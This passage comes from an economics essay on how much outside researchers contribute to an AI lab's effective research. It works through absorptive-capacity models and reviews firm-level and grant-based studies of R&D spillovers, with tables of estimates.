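With 200 insiders, 800 outsiders and d at 0.5, U is again 200. One more insider raises U by 0.5, and one more outsider raises it by 0.125. If b is 1, the insider adds 1.5 to effective research, twelve times the 0.125 that the outsider adds.

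This is lower than the outsiders' average contribution. Together the 800 outsiders add 200 to effective research, or 0.25 each. Setting w to 0.25 makes E = L + wX give the right total at one date. The lower figure is the right weight for judging whether a lab gains more from one extra insider or twelve extra outsiders.

The next table shows how the values change with difficulty when there are 100 insiders and 100 outsiders, again with b at 1.

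| Difficulty (d) | Value of one more insider | Value of one more outsider | Effective spillover coefficient | Effective research (E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 200 |
| 0.25 | 1.19 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 175 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 150 |
| 0.75 | 1.19 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 125 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The coefficient falls quickly as absorption gets harder. The value of an insider rises at first and then falls, because insiders can't help with absorption when it is effortless or impossible. Leahy and Neary show that both patterns hold in their general model too. Greater difficulty lowers the lab's effective research all the way down the table, even where it raises the value of an insider.

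Leahy and Neary also add a variable for research from outside the industry, such as university research. A firm again needs its own research to use this outside research. The firm's own researchers therefore have one more source to draw on, which raises their value and lowers the relative value of a competitor's researcher.

### How fast usable outside research grows

To estimate r, an analyst needs the growth rate of U. In the 1989 equation, ln U = ln γ + ln X. If difficulty stays the same, γ changes only when L does, and a 1% rise in L raises γ by ε%. Usable outside research therefore grows at:

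g_U = g_X + ε · g_L

If γ has levelled off, so that hiring more people no longer helps the lab learn, ε is 0 and g_U is simply g_X.

Absorptive capacity has to level off because a lab can't use more than all of the outside research. Grünfeld suggests the curve γ = aL / (1 + aL), which levels off at 1, where a measures how much a lab's own research helps it learn. On this curve, ε equals 1 − γ, the share of outside research that the lab can't yet use.

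In the invented example from the first section, lab staff grow at 0.8 a year and outsiders at 0.3. If the lab can use 10% of outside research, U grows at 1.02 a year, faster than either group of researchers, because the amount of outside research is growing and the lab is also learning to use more of it. U's growth rate falls to 0.70 when the lab can use half of outside research and to 0.38 when it can use 90%. With lab staff growing this fast, the share the lab can use would rise from 10% to 86% in five years, so U grows very rapidly for only a short period.

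In Kamien and Zang's form, ln U = ln(1 − d) + d · ln L + (1 − d) · ln X. With d constant, this gives:

g_U = d · g_L + (1 − d) · g_X

This is a weighted average of the two growth rates, so U can't grow faster than both groups. In the example, U grows at 0.55 when d is 0.5.

The table below shows what these growth rates imply for r if software efficiency grows at 1.0 a year. It assumes b is 1 and U currently equals L, so E grows at a rate halfway between g_L and g_U.

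| Assumption about outside research | Growth of U | Growth of E | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored (labs only) | – | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| γ has levelled off | 0.30 | 0.55 | 1.82 |
| 1989 form, lab can use half | 0.70 | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| 1989 form, lab can use 10% | 1.02 | 0.91 | 1.10 |
| Kamien and Zang, d = 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 1.48 |

An analyst who uses E = L + wX with a fixed w in effect assumes that γ has levelled off. In this example, that assumption produces the highest r. If absorptive capacity is still rising, usable outside research grows faster than the number of outsiders, and the estimate of r falls towards the labs-only figure or even below it. So including a slower-growing group of outsiders can lower r, and on Grünfeld's curve it does so whenever γ is less than g_X / g_L, which is 0.375 here.

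A lab's usable research probably could not outgrow both groups for long, because that result depends on a feature of the 1989 equation that Leahy and Neary find unsatisfactory. The equation makes absorptive capacity depend on the firm's own research but not on the amount of outside research. If 200 insiders can use a quarter of what 800 outsiders produce, they can also use a quarter of what 80,000 produce. This seems to conflict with Cohen and Levinthal's own remark that a firm needs more staff to keep up with a faster-moving field. In Kamien and Zang's form, the usable share is (1 − d) · (L/X)^d, so with d at 0.5 the same increase in outsiders would reduce it from 25% to 2.5%.

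Leahy and Neary also object to Cohen and Levinthal's assumption that the harder absorption is, the more an extra unit of own research helps with it. This is plausible when difficulty d is low but can't be right as d approaches 1, where the firm can use no outside ideas however many people it hires.

Kamien and Zang's form also has a flaw. If a lab is much larger than the field outside it, U exceeds X, which makes no sense. With d at 0.5, this happens when insiders outnumber outsiders by more than four to one. That is unlikely when a lab is compared with the whole of machine learning, but more likely if the analyst counts only outsiders in a narrow speciality.

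Both growth formulas also assume that d is constant. It would rise if, for example, labs' large-scale methods drifted away from what university researchers can study. Starting from 200 insiders, 800 outsiders and d at 0.5, raising d by 0.05 a year would reduce the growth of U from 0.55 to about 0.38. Labs may have some control over d. In Kamien and Zang's game, firms choose how specialised to make their research, and a firm that chooses a narrower approach leaks less to its competitor but also finds the competitor's work harder to use.

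### Why counting insiders is not enough

This might seem to support the labs-only count. If outside ideas enter a frontier model only when an insider recognises them and makes them work, perhaps the number of insiders already reflects what outsiders contribute, and counting outsiders separately would count their ideas twice.

This argument confuses a necessary input with the only input. In Kamien and Zang's form, U is zero if either L or X is zero, so insiders and outsiders are both necessary. If the lab keeps its 200 researchers while the number of outsiders rises from 800 to 3,200, usable outside research doubles from 200 to 400, and effective research rises by half. A labs-only count would show no change in research input, and an analyst who used it would attribute the resulting progress to something else, such as unusually productive staff.

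The error matters most when insiders and outsiders stop growing together. If the lab's staff alone doubles, from 200 to 400, effective research rises by only 71%. A tenfold increase in staff multiplies it by 6.6. This case applies if a lab automates its own research while outsiders carry on as before. An analyst who assumed that outside ideas come automatically with each insider would overestimate how much automation increases research input.

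Letting d approach 1 in the growth formula does little to save the argument. U then grows at almost the same rate as lab staff, but the lab can use almost no outside research, so the insiders have hardly anything to pass on.

A better defence of the labs-only count is that insiders have limited time to read. If each insider can follow the work of at most two outsiders, 200 insiders can follow 400 outsiders, and the other 400 add nothing. As long as there are at least two outsiders per insider, usable outside research grows as fast as lab staff, so the labs-only count gives the right growth rate.

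This could be true for a while, but it is least likely to last when the choice of count matters most. If lab staff grow at 0.8 a year and outsiders at 0.3, the number of outsiders per insider falls from four to two in about seventeen months, after which the insiders have time to follow everyone. Even before then, more outsiders would probably help, because insiders with limited time try to read the best work, and the best 400 projects out of 3,200 are likely to be better than the best 400 out of 800. Cohen and Levinthal's definition of absorptive capacity includes the ability to recognise which ideas are valuable, and this ability is more useful when there are more ideas to choose from.

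A harder problem is that all of these equations assume a lab can use more outside research as it grows. *R&D/Returns Causality*, a study of why firms that do more research also seem to get more out of it, questions this assumption for industry leaders. It is unclear what a firm that does half of its industry's research could learn from firms that do 5% each, if those firms are only catching up. Similarly, a frontier lab far ahead of everyone else might find few outside ideas worth absorbing, even with plenty of staff who could absorb them.

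## What firm and country data show

To estimate how much organisations gain from outside research, economists compare firms whose outside pools differ in size or have grown at different rates. Jaffe (1986), in *Technological Opportunity and Spillovers of R&D*, made an early comparison of this kind, using data on 432 US firms in the 1970s. Jaffe built the pools with the cosine weights described earlier. He then related each firm's patents, profits and stock-market value to its own research, to the pool, and to the two multiplied together:

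ln Y = γ · ln R + b · ln P + m · ln R · ln P

Y is the outcome, R is the firm's own research spending and P is the pool. As in Griliches's equation, γ is the effect of the firm's own research and b is the effect of the pool. The new term, m, lets the effect of each depend on the amount of the other. A 1% larger pool changes Y by b + m · ln R per cent, so if m is positive, firms that do more research gain more from others' research.

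Jaffe found that firms got more patents per dollar of research when other firms did a lot of research in the same fields. He estimated that if every firm spent 10% more on research, the number of patents would rise by about 20%, with more than half of the increase coming from spillovers. When other firms did more research in the same fields, profits and market value were higher for firms that did a lot of research themselves but lower for firms that did little.

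This fits Cohen and Levinthal's theory that firms need their own research to learn from others. But the theory doesn't explain why these firms lost money, since failing to learn should only keep a firm from gaining. Presumably some of the outside research came from competitors, who used it to take these firms' customers.

Jaffe also faced a problem that affects almost all of this evidence. If a scientific advance makes it easier to invent things in some field, firms in that field will do more research and get more patents, even if none of them learns anything from the others. Jaffe gave each cluster of technologically similar firms its own constant, which controls for any lasting advantage of working in a particular field, but not for fields becoming easier at different times.

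### Separating learning from business stealing

Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen tried to solve both problems in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (2013). They followed 705 US firms from 1981 to 2001 and gave each firm two pools of the kind described earlier, a technology pool weighted by similarity in patents and a product-market pool weighted by similarity in sales. IBM and Intel, for example, have worked on similar technology but sold mostly different products, so Intel's research counts heavily in IBM's technology pool but little in its product-market pool.

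If firms learn from each other, a larger technology pool should raise a firm's patents, productivity and market value. If firms also steal each other's business, a larger product-market pool should lower a firm's market value. It shouldn't affect productivity, because losing customers doesn't make a firm worse at using its staff and machines.

The two pools vary separately, as this approach requires. Their correlation is 0.43 in the larger sample that Lucking and colleagues later assembled. Both studies include a constant for each firm and another for each year in the productivity and market-value equations. In effect, they test whether a firm did better than usual in the year after its pool grew faster than other firms' pools.

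That still leaves the possibility that good news in a field raises both research and productivity there. Both studies therefore use changes in tax credits for research, in the following steps:

1. Work out from the addresses of the inventors on a firm's patents which US states it does research in.
2. Calculate how much state and federal taxes add to or take off the firm's cost of research each year.
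3. Combine the other firms' tax costs, using the same weights as in the pool.
4. Use the result to predict the pool, and relate the firm's performance to the predicted pool rather than the actual one.

If California makes its research tax credit more generous, firms with laboratories there have a reason to do more research. A firm in Ohio that works on similar technology then has a larger spillover pool, for a reason unrelated to its own prospects. The method fails if states tend to introduce credits when their technology firms are about to do well anyway.

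The table gives the percentage change in each outcome when a pool grows by 1%. The last three columns come from the update by Lucking and colleagues, which covers 1,985 firms and runs to 2015, except for the patent data, which end in 2006.

| Outcome | Technology pool, 2013 study | Technology pool, update | Technology pool, update with tax instruments | Product-market pool, update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
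| Market value | 0.381 | 0.324 | 0.102 | −0.086 |
| Patents, weighted by citations | 0.417 | 0.284 | 0.269 | −0.079 |
| Productivity | 0.191 | 0.236 | 0.287 | −0.010 |
| Research spending relative to sales | 0.100 | 0.125 | 0.198 | 0.054 |

Most of the estimated effects have the sign the theory predicts. Rivals' research lowers a firm's market value and has no detectable effect on its productivity. Contrary to the theory, rivals' research also seems to reduce patenting, which the 2013 study did not find. Lucking and colleagues suggest that firms may put less effort into patenting when competitors' research makes their own less profitable.

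The tax instruments hardly change the results for patents and slightly strengthen those for productivity, but they reduce the effect on market value by two-thirds, probably because share prices and research budgets rise together when investors become enthusiastic about a technology. This may also explain why the effect on market value was 48% larger in the decade around the dot-com boom, while the effect on productivity barely changed. The patent and productivity results are therefore more useful for judging how much firms learn.

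The bottom row is relevant to the concern, raised in the discussion of absorptive capacity, that labs may hire partly because there is more outside research to exploit. When a firm's technology pool grows by 10%, its research spending relative to sales rises by a little over 1%, or about 2% with the tax instruments. (The text of the update gives 12.5%, but a coefficient of 0.125 implies 1.25%.) So outside research probably causes some of the growth in firms' own research, but not much of it.

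### Why a high social return does not mean a high weight

Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen concluded that the return on research to society is at least twice the return to the firm that pays for it. This ratio is not a value for outside researchers, and the calculation behind the updated figures in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2018) shows why.

The median firm sells $2.345 worth of goods a year for every dollar in its research stock. To convert the effect of a 1% change into the effect of one dollar, we multiply by this ratio:

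Social return = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.231) = 57.7%

Private return = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.5 × 0.086) = 13.6%

The 0.015 is the effect of a firm's own research on its productivity, and the 0.231 is the effect of the technology pool when the product-market pool is left out. The 0.086 is the business-stealing effect from the table. Lucking and colleagues assume that half of it is lost sales and half is lower prices.

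An extra dollar of research therefore adds about 58 cents a year to the output of the whole economy. Of this, about 3.5 cents come from the firm itself and 54 cents from all the other firms. The firm's private return is higher than 3.5 cents because it also takes about 10 cents' worth of sales from rivals. By these estimates, roughly three-quarters of the private reward for research comes from business stealing. (The same calculation in the 2013 study gave 55% for society and 20.7% for the firm.)

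The 54 cents is the total gain to everyone who benefits. If 2,000 firms shared it equally, each would gain less than 0.03 cents, which is under a hundredth of what the firm gains from its own dollar before any business stealing. The spillover weight w describes what one lab gains from one outside researcher, so it corresponds to the 0.03 cents, not the 54. A social return four times the private return is therefore compatible with a w of 0.01.

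A small w can still have a large effect, because each firm also receives 0.03 cents from every dollar any other firm spends.

### Where the researchers live

Economists who weight research only by technology may mistake the effects of being near other firms for the effects of shared technology. In *Spillovers in Space*, Lychagin, Pinkse and colleagues (2014) studied 1,383 US manufacturers from 1980 to 2000 and added a third pool of outside research for each firm, weighted by geography. They used inventors' home addresses to locate each firm's research among 2,070 counties, whereas earlier studies had usually measured the distance between headquarters. They assumed that the value of outside research halves with every 200 km.

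With all three pools in the equation, a 1% increase in the geographic pool is associated with a 0.84% rise in productivity, compared with 0.65% for the technology pool and 0.12% for the product-market pool. The technology figure is 0.92% when that pool is included alone, so adding the other two removes nearly a third of the apparent effect of shared technology.

Measuring firms' locations by their headquarters roughly halves the geographic effect, to 0.44. This suggests that ideas spread much more through researchers than through managers. Lychagin and colleagues illustrate how the effect declines with distance by imagining a laboratory with a research stock of $500 million and a firm whose inventors all live in Los Angeles. The laboratory raises the firm's productivity by 0.84% if it is also in Los Angeles, 0.43% if it is in San Diego, 0.13% if it is in San Francisco and almost nothing if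 it is in Seattle.

Lychagin and colleagues found no sign that the geographic pool matters more for firms that also have large technology or product-market pools, as it should if geography matters simply because neighbouring firms work on more similar things. They favour explanations based on personal contact and on engineers who change jobs without moving house. If they are right, some spillovers reach a frontier lab through hiring, and outside researchers who live nearby should count for more than equally relevant ones far away.

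Lychagin and colleagues estimated that the value of outside research halved after 247 km in the 1980s and after 254 km in the 1990s, as the internet spread. They concluded that distance was as important as ever. But each estimate has a standard error of nearly 100 km, so a fairly large change could have gone unnoticed. The data also end in 2000, before it was common to release research code online.

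### Evidence on absorptive capacity

Jaffe's interaction term is indirect evidence that firms need their own research to use other people's. Griffith, Redding and Van Reenen (2004), in *Mapping the Two Faces of R&D*, looked for the effect in manufacturing industries in twelve OECD countries. They measured how far each industry's productivity was behind that of the leading country in the same industry, and in simplified form estimated:

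productivity growth = ρ · (research / output) + δ₁ · gap + δ₂ · gap · (research / output)

The coefficient ρ is the effect of research on innovation, which an industry gets regardless of how advanced it is. δ₁ is the speed at which industries catch up without doing research, and δ₂ is the extra catching up that research makes possible. Griffith and colleagues found that ρ and δ₂ were both positive and economically important. Research therefore helped industries to innovate and to copy the leader, and the return to research was higher in countries that were further behind.

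This is good evidence that absorptive capacity exists, but it concerns followers. An industry that leads the world has a gap of zero, so the equation assumes that it learns nothing from others, however much research it does. A frontier lab can learn from less advanced organisations, as the example of residual connections shows, but a study of catching up can't measure how much it gains from them.

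Adams (2006), in *Learning, Internal Research, and Spillovers*, measured absorption more directly. He surveyed about 200 industrial laboratories of US firms that made chemicals, machinery, electrical equipment and motor vehicles. He asked how much they spent on learning about outside research, separately from spending on their own projects. Laboratories with access to more university research spent more on following universities, and those with access to more industrial research spent more on following other companies.

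These results don't depend on measuring productivity, so they are a useful check on the other studies. Managers would be unlikely to pay staff to follow outside research if they thought it worthless. The results also suggest that at least part of absorption is a separate activity that takes up researchers' time, so a lab's headcount L includes some people who are learning instead of inventing. In Cohen and Levinthal's 1989 model, by contrast, absorption is a by-product of doing research.

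### The random-weights test

All of these studies assume that the weights in the pool reflect who learns from whom. Keller (1996), in *Are International R&D Spillovers Trade-related?*, tested this assumption on Coe and Helpman's import-weighted pools. Coe and Helpman had concluded that countries benefit from the research of the countries they buy from. Keller replaced the import shares with random numbers, repeated the analysis 1,000 times and averaged the results.

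With the real import shares, a 1% increase in the foreign pool is associated with a 0.092% increase in productivity. With random shares, the increase averages 0.157%, and the equation explains 70% of the variation in productivity instead of 63%. The real shares might have done worse only because the equation attributed some of their effect to domestic research. Keller therefore fitted productivity to domestic research alone, then used the foreign pool to explain the remaining variation. The random shares still did slightly better, at 0.043 against 0.037.

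In one of the random draws, Canada buys more from Portugal than from the United States, and Japan gets 4% of its imports from the United States instead of the actual 46%. That draw gives the same estimate as the real data. Keller concluded that the evidence does little to support the idea that research spills over through trade.

Coe and Hoffmaister replied in 1999 that Keller's random weights were less random than they seemed. Keller had drawn a number between 0 and 1 for each of a country's 21 partners, then scaled the numbers to add up to 1. Weights made this way average just under 5% and very rarely exceed 10%, so every country's pool is close to a simple average of all foreign research. When Coe and Hoffmaister used a different kind of random weight, the apparent spillovers disappeared.

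The reply gives good support to the claim that foreign research matters, but much less to the claim that it spreads through imports, since a simple average of everyone's research works at least as well as an average weighted by trade. Ideas may reach all of these countries about equally, through journals, conferences and foreign students. Or productivity and research may both have been rising in most rich countries for other reasons, in which case almost any average of foreign research would seem to have an effect.

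This adds to the earlier doubts about choosing weights for AI by how well the resulting pool tracks software progress. Machine learning research has grown in many places at once, so an analyst should also test a simple average. Unless the preferred weights fit clearly better than that average, their fit is not evidence for them.

### Shocks that firms share

*Do Spillovers Matter When Estimating Private Returns to R&D?* (Eberhardt, Helmers and Strauss, 2011) makes a more general objection. Related firms or industries may do well or badly at the same time because they are all reacting to the same event, such as a financial crisis or a fall in the price of computers. Economists who estimate a pool coefficient implicitly assume that these firms or industries are learning from each other.

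Giving each year its own constant only partly solves this. Let f_t be the size of a shock in year t and φ_i the strength of firm i's reaction to it, so that the shock changes the firm's productivity by φ_i · f_t. The constant for that year removes the average reaction, which leaves:

(φ_i − average φ) · f_t

Firms that patent in the same fields probably react to shocks in similar ways. If cheaper computers help electronics firms more than others, those firms may all do more research. Each firm then has higher productivity and a larger pool of other firms' research, so an economist will find a spillover even if there isn't one.

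The results of Lychagin and colleagues suggest that this is a real danger. Taken literally, their coefficients imply that productivity would triple if every firm doubled its research, whereas those in the update by Lucking and colleagues imply a rise of about 19%. Part of the difficulty is that the estimates include a constant for each firm. These constants remove the differences between firms, which account for about 95% of the variation in their pools, so the estimates use only the remaining 5%. When Lychagin and colleagues used a different method, designed for cases where a firm's own research responds to its productivity, the technology coefficient fell from 0.65 to 0.20 and the geographic one from 0.84 to 0.42. Both remained statistically significant, although a standard test suggested that the method's assumptions did not hold.

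Eberhardt and colleagues studied twelve manufacturing industries in ten OECD countries from 1980 to 2005. They let each industry react to unobserved shocks in its own way, instead of building a pool, and estimated how much effect its own research still had. The return to an industry's own research was sizeable when they ignored the links between industries, but "at best modest" when they allowed for them.

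They take this as a strong sign that spillovers exist and can't be separated from the effects of own research. The first conclusion seems too strong. An idea that spreads through every industry looks just like a shared shock, so the method removes both and can't tell how much of each there was. The result does show that a firm's or industry's own research can get credit for things that happened elsewhere. Similarly, Lychagin and colleagues find that a firm's own research has an effect of 0.050 when they leave out all three pools and 0.001 when they include them. Counting only researchers at the labs risks the same error of crediting the labs' research with progress that came from elsewhere.

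The tax-credit evidence is the best answer to the objection, because a change in one state's tax law is not a shock to a technology. The results for rivals also offer some reassurance. In both the 2013 study and the update, rivals' research has a negative effect on a firm's market value. If shared good news were driving everything, the effect would be positive, because firms that sell in the same markets would prosper together.

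### From a coefficient to a weight

Together, the firm studies make it unlikely that outside research is worth nothing to the firms they cover, which counts against the labs-only rule, at least as a general principle. The technology pool's effect on productivity has also been stable. Lucking and colleagues estimate it at 0.206 in the late 1980s and 0.196 in 2010–15.

A significant pool coefficient doesn't show how firms benefited. They may have read patents, hired a competitor's engineers or bought better equipment from a supplier in a related field, and only some of these benefits belong in wX. The coefficient also misses gains that reach all firms equally, because the constants for each year absorb them. If a university published a method that every company used, these studies would record no spillover. Open research on AI may well have effects of this kind.

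One might still hope to borrow a number. As explained earlier, the value of a weighted outsider, measured in a lab's own researchers, is (b/γ) · (S/P), where S is the lab's own research stock. The studies by Bloom, Lucking and their co-authors supply several estimates of b/γ:

| Outcome and study | Own research (γ) | Technology pool (b) | b/γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents, update | 0.170 | 0.284 | 1.7 |
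| Patents, update with tax instruments | 0.120 | 0.269 | 2.2 |
| Patents, 2013 study | 0.104 | 0.417 | 4.0 |
| Productivity, 2013 study | 0.043 | 0.191 | 4.4 |
| Productivity, update | 0.015 | 0.236 | 15.7 |

The ratio varies ninefold, although the studies share a method and many of the same firms. The main reason is that γ is small and hard to measure in the productivity equations. These equations already count a firm's researchers as labor and their equipment as capital, so those terms absorb part of the effect of research. This tends to make γ too low and b/γ too high. The ratios from the patent equations are probably more relevant to AI because patents are closer to what the idea production function describes, although firms patent only some of what they discover.

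The choice of ratio affects r. In the earlier example, software efficiency grows at 1.0 a year, the lab's research at 0.8 and the pool at 0.34. With a ratio of 1.7, research input grows at 0.51 a year and r is about 2.0. With a ratio of 15.7, research input grows at 0.37 and r is about 2.7.

Even a reliable ratio would not give one value of w for every lab, because S/P depends on the firm's size. In Lucking and colleagues' sample, the average firm has a research stock of $579 million and a technology pool of $54 billion. With a ratio of 15.7, a weighted dollar of outside research is worth about 17 cents of that firm's own research. For a firm with the median stock and pool, it is worth little more than 1 cent. A frontier lab may do a far larger share of its field's research than either of these firms, which would make its S/P higher.

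The firms in these studies also differ from AI labs in what they do. Most are manufacturers, and all have patents. Lucking and colleagues find that the pool's effect on productivity is about a third larger in manufacturing than elsewhere, though the difference is only weakly significant. An AI lab that doesn't patent a training method can keep it secret indefinitely, so its rivals may learn less from it than one manufacturer learns from another.

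The most important difference is probably who the outsiders are. Lucking and colleagues count only research by companies listed on the stock market, and Lychagin and colleagues say they leave out public and academic research. Many of the outside researchers in X work at universities, so a coefficient estimated from corporate research budgets provides little evidence about them.

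## What sudden changes in outside research show

To find out what firms gain from universities and other publicly funded research, economists have looked for changes in that research that firms did not cause.

Research at universities and companies can grow together just because a field has become more promising, which was also a problem in the studies of listed companies. But if universities get more money because of a quirk in the grant rules, any later change in companies' research probably comes from the extra university research. This inference holds only if the quirk has no other effect on companies, the same condition the tax-credit studies had to meet.

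### Medical grants near the cut-off

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, found such a quirk at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of medical research. Committees of scientists rank grant applications on their own scientific topic. Each NIH institute, usually responsible for one group of diseases, then funds applications for those diseases in order of rank until its money runs out.

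Applications just above and just below the cut-off are of similar quality, so luck largely determines which research areas do well there. If six applications on cell signalling in cancer fall close to the cut-off, we would expect the institute to fund three. If it funds four, that area gets a windfall. A windfall in one year does not predict an area's funding in the next, which it would if windfalls went to the most promising areas.

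Using NIH grants from 1980 to 2005, Azoulay and colleagues estimated that an extra $10 million for a research area led to 2.7 more patents by private firms. They counted all patents in related areas, whether or not the patents cited NIH research. This total would not have risen if public money had only replaced research that firms would have paid for themselves. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 5.3. A comparison that doesn't rely on windfalls gives a more precise figure of 3.6, but is more open to the objection that promising science attracts more funding.

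### Energy grants that states topped up

*Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D* (Myers and Lanahan, 2022) studies US Department of Energy grants to small firms. Some states automatically add 25% to 100% to any such grant that a local firm wins. According to the National Academies' *Technical Appendix to Chapter 5*, which draws on an earlier version of the study, states did this to support young companies in general, not because of the quality of particular projects. So if laser firms happen to be in states that top up grants and battery firms are not, laser research gets extra money for a reason unrelated to its prospects.

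Myers and Lanahan compared the wording of the grant topics and patents to work out which of about 10,000 patent categories each grant was meant to help. They then counted new patents in those categories by anyone in the world. For every patent by a firm that received a grant, other inventors produced about three more. Myers (2023), in *The Economics of Science*, reports that an extra $1 million led to 2.94 patents, of which the recipients produced 0.75.

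These figures add up the gains of everyone who benefits, as do the social returns estimated for listed companies. The spillover weight w is the gain to a single lab, so the figures are not estimates of w. But they show who benefits and when, which helps in choosing the relative weights of different outsiders.

### How far ideas travel and how long they take

In both studies, much of the benefit went to fields that the grants did not target. Myers found that 37% of the extra patents were in categories that closely matched the grant's topic, 40% in moderate matches and 23% in loose ones. In the earlier version of the study, other US inventors produced 0.5 patents for each patent by a grant recipient if only close matches counted, and 2.5 if loose ones counted too. An analyst who defines a field narrowly can therefore miss most of the spillovers.

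The NIH study allows a rough estimate of how much a distant field should count. Azoulay and colleagues estimated that $10 million for one disease area led to 1.4 patents in that area and 2.2 in all the others. Their data covered 17 disease areas. If these were equally large and equally related, each of the other 16 gained 0.14 patents, a tenth of what the target area gained. A dollar for research on another disease therefore produced about a tenth as many patents in a given area as a dollar for its own research. Together, though, grants for the 16 other areas contributed more to an area than its own grants did.

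The same could be true of AI. Even if a researcher in robotics or computer vision should count for only a tenth as much as an outsider who works on language models, ignoring such researchers would be a mistake when there are many of them. The figure of a tenth may not apply to AI, because medical fields share a lot of basic biology. A discovery about cell division, for example, is relevant to many diseases.

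Medical research also takes a long time to reach firms. Of the NIH grants awarded in the early 1980s, only about 20% had produced research that a patent cited within ten years. For grants from the early 1990s, the share was on course to reach nearly 40%. Fifteen years after funding, the share was over 60% for allergy and infectious diseases but about 20% for mental health. These delays include the time to do the research, publish it and obtain a patent. In AI the delay is probably much shorter, since researchers often post their papers and code online as soon as they finish.

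As long as outside research grows steadily, a delay in its reaching a lab has no effect on r. But suppose the number of outside researchers grew at 0.1 a year until four years ago and has grown at 0.3 since. If their ideas take five years to reach a lab, the outside research that the lab uses today is still growing at 0.1. Suppose also that lab staff grow at 0.8, software improves at 1.0, and the two groups contribute equally. Then r is 2.2, compared with 1.8 if the ideas arrive at once.

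### Papers, people and inventions

Neither study shows how the benefits reached firms. *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2023) compares three routes: published papers, people with doctorates and university patents. It follows 3,372 listed US companies from 1986 to 2015 and estimates how much of each was relevant to a given company.

For papers, they divided natural science into 25 broad fields and gave the most weight to the fields in which the company published. For university patents, they did the same with much narrower patent categories. For people, they used a language model to compare summaries of US doctoral dissertations with summaries of the company's patents. In 2000, for example, Arifur Rahman completed a dissertation at MIT on the wiring inside computer chips. The model matched it to patents held by the chip company Lattice, which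 hired Rahman the following year.

The sudden changes in this study came from Congress. Federal agencies tend to get larger research budgets when the subcommittee that oversees them has more Democrats, or when the majority party has only a narrow lead on it. Arora and colleagues predicted each agency's budget from the make-up of its subcommittees, then worked out which kinds of research the agency usually funds and which companies rely on them. If an agency that funds a lot of materials science gets more money because its subcommittee has changed, companies that depend on materials science have more public research to draw on, for a reason unrelated to technology.

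This correction reverses one of the results. In a simple comparison, companies had slightly more patents of their own when there were more relevant university patents. When Arora and colleagues used only the changes in university patents that could be predicted from politics, companies had fewer patents when there were more university patents.

The table shows the approximate percentage change in each outcome when the relevant supply of papers, PhDs or university patents grows by 1%. Asterisks mark estimates that are not statistically significant at the 5% level.

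| Company outcome | Public papers | New PhDs | University patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | 0.021* | 0.338 | −0.256 |
| Scientific papers | −0.008* | 0.139 | −0.162 |
| Eminent scientists employed | 0.015 | 0.047 | −0.033 |
| Research spending | 0.014* | 0.225 | −0.203* |

A larger supply of PhDs raised all four measures of corporate research, presumably because it made researchers easier and cheaper to hire. University patents reduced at least three of these measures. Companies' market value also fell relative to their assets, whereas it should have risen if they were buying university inventions instead of making their own. Arora and colleagues conclude that university inventions mostly helped competitors, such as start-ups.

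Papers had almost no effect. Marginal Revolution's *Is Science a Public Good?* (2024) compares this to the French Laundry, a famous restaurant that stayed in business after its chef published the recipes. On this view, ideas are in people's heads and often don't move unless those people do.

The study may understate how much papers matter. Its measure of relevant papers uses only 25 fields, so it can't distinguish a paper on language models from one on an unrelated part of computer science. The measure of PhDs is much finer. A dissertation that resembles a company's patents is also itself relevant research, so some of the apparent effect of people may be an effect of their findings. Finally, the study compares companies with each other in the same year, so it can't detect a benefit that all of them shared.

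Other evidence suggests that published knowledge does matter. *Real Effects of Academic Research Revisited* (Jaffe, Shupp and Tartari, 2025), a review of several decades of research, concludes that universities contribute to innovation through new knowledge as well as through training and technology transfer.

Arora and colleagues found that university patents reduced corporate research, while Azoulay and colleagues found that NIH grants increased private patenting. The results differ partly because the two studies count different firms. If a start-up patents something that a listed company would otherwise have patented, Arora and colleagues record a loss, but Azoulay and colleagues record no change, because they count patents by all private firms. Medicine also seems to be unusual, since more university patents led companies to publish less on average in other fields but not in the life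 sciences.

### Companies at the frontier

Frontier labs are not average companies, so it matters whether leading companies responded differently. Arora and colleagues counted a company as at the technological frontier in any year it was in the top tenth for novel patents, meaning patents that combined technical categories in a new way.

A 1% increase in relevant university patents reduced patenting by about 0.22% at non-frontier companies and had an effect close to zero at frontier companies. A 1% increase in relevant PhDs raised patenting by about 0.26% at non-frontier companies and 0.39% at frontier ones. Arora and colleagues suggest that frontier companies need inventions that universities can't readily supply, but can make good use of the people universities train.

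The size of this difference is uncertain because a company with many novel patents in a given year necessarily has many patents that year. But the pattern is similar for the companies' scientific papers, which the definition affects less directly. University patents reduced publishing by frontier companies less than half as much as publishing by other companies, and PhDs increased it more.

Papers may also be more useful at the frontier. *The Effect of University Science on Corporate Innovation*, a revised version of the study accepted by *Management Science* in 2026, still finds little immediate response to university papers on average. But it also finds that papers and corporate research complement each other more strongly in companies near the frontier and in the life sciences. This fits the theory of absorptive capacity, since these companies probably have more staff who can use what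 they read.

AI companies probably have this ability too. Arora and colleagues mention AI as an exception to large companies' general retreat from scientific research. Companies' share of the papers at the International Conference on Machine Learning, a leading conference in the field, rose from 10% in 2004 to 30% in 2016. So evidence about the average company doesn't show that frontier labs learn nothing from papers.

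Giving university inventions a negative weight in E = L + wX would also be wrong, because the study measures how much research companies did, not how much their technology improved. If a lab adopts a training method from a university instead of developing its own, it may publish and patent less while its models improve just as quickly. The university has then done work the lab would otherwise have had to do, which is what w is supposed to measure.

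### Counting the same contribution twice

The results for PhDs raise a different problem for counting AI researchers. When a lab hires someone with a doctorate, that person joins the lab's headcount, L. An analyst who also credits universities for training that person counts the same contribution twice.

This needn't happen if X is a simple headcount, because someone who leaves a university for a lab moves from X to L. It happens when the weight w is based on everything universities do for firms. The NIH study, for example, deliberately includes patents by NIH-trained scientists who went to work for companies. That makes sense for judging the value of public funding, but a weight derived from that figure would be too high.

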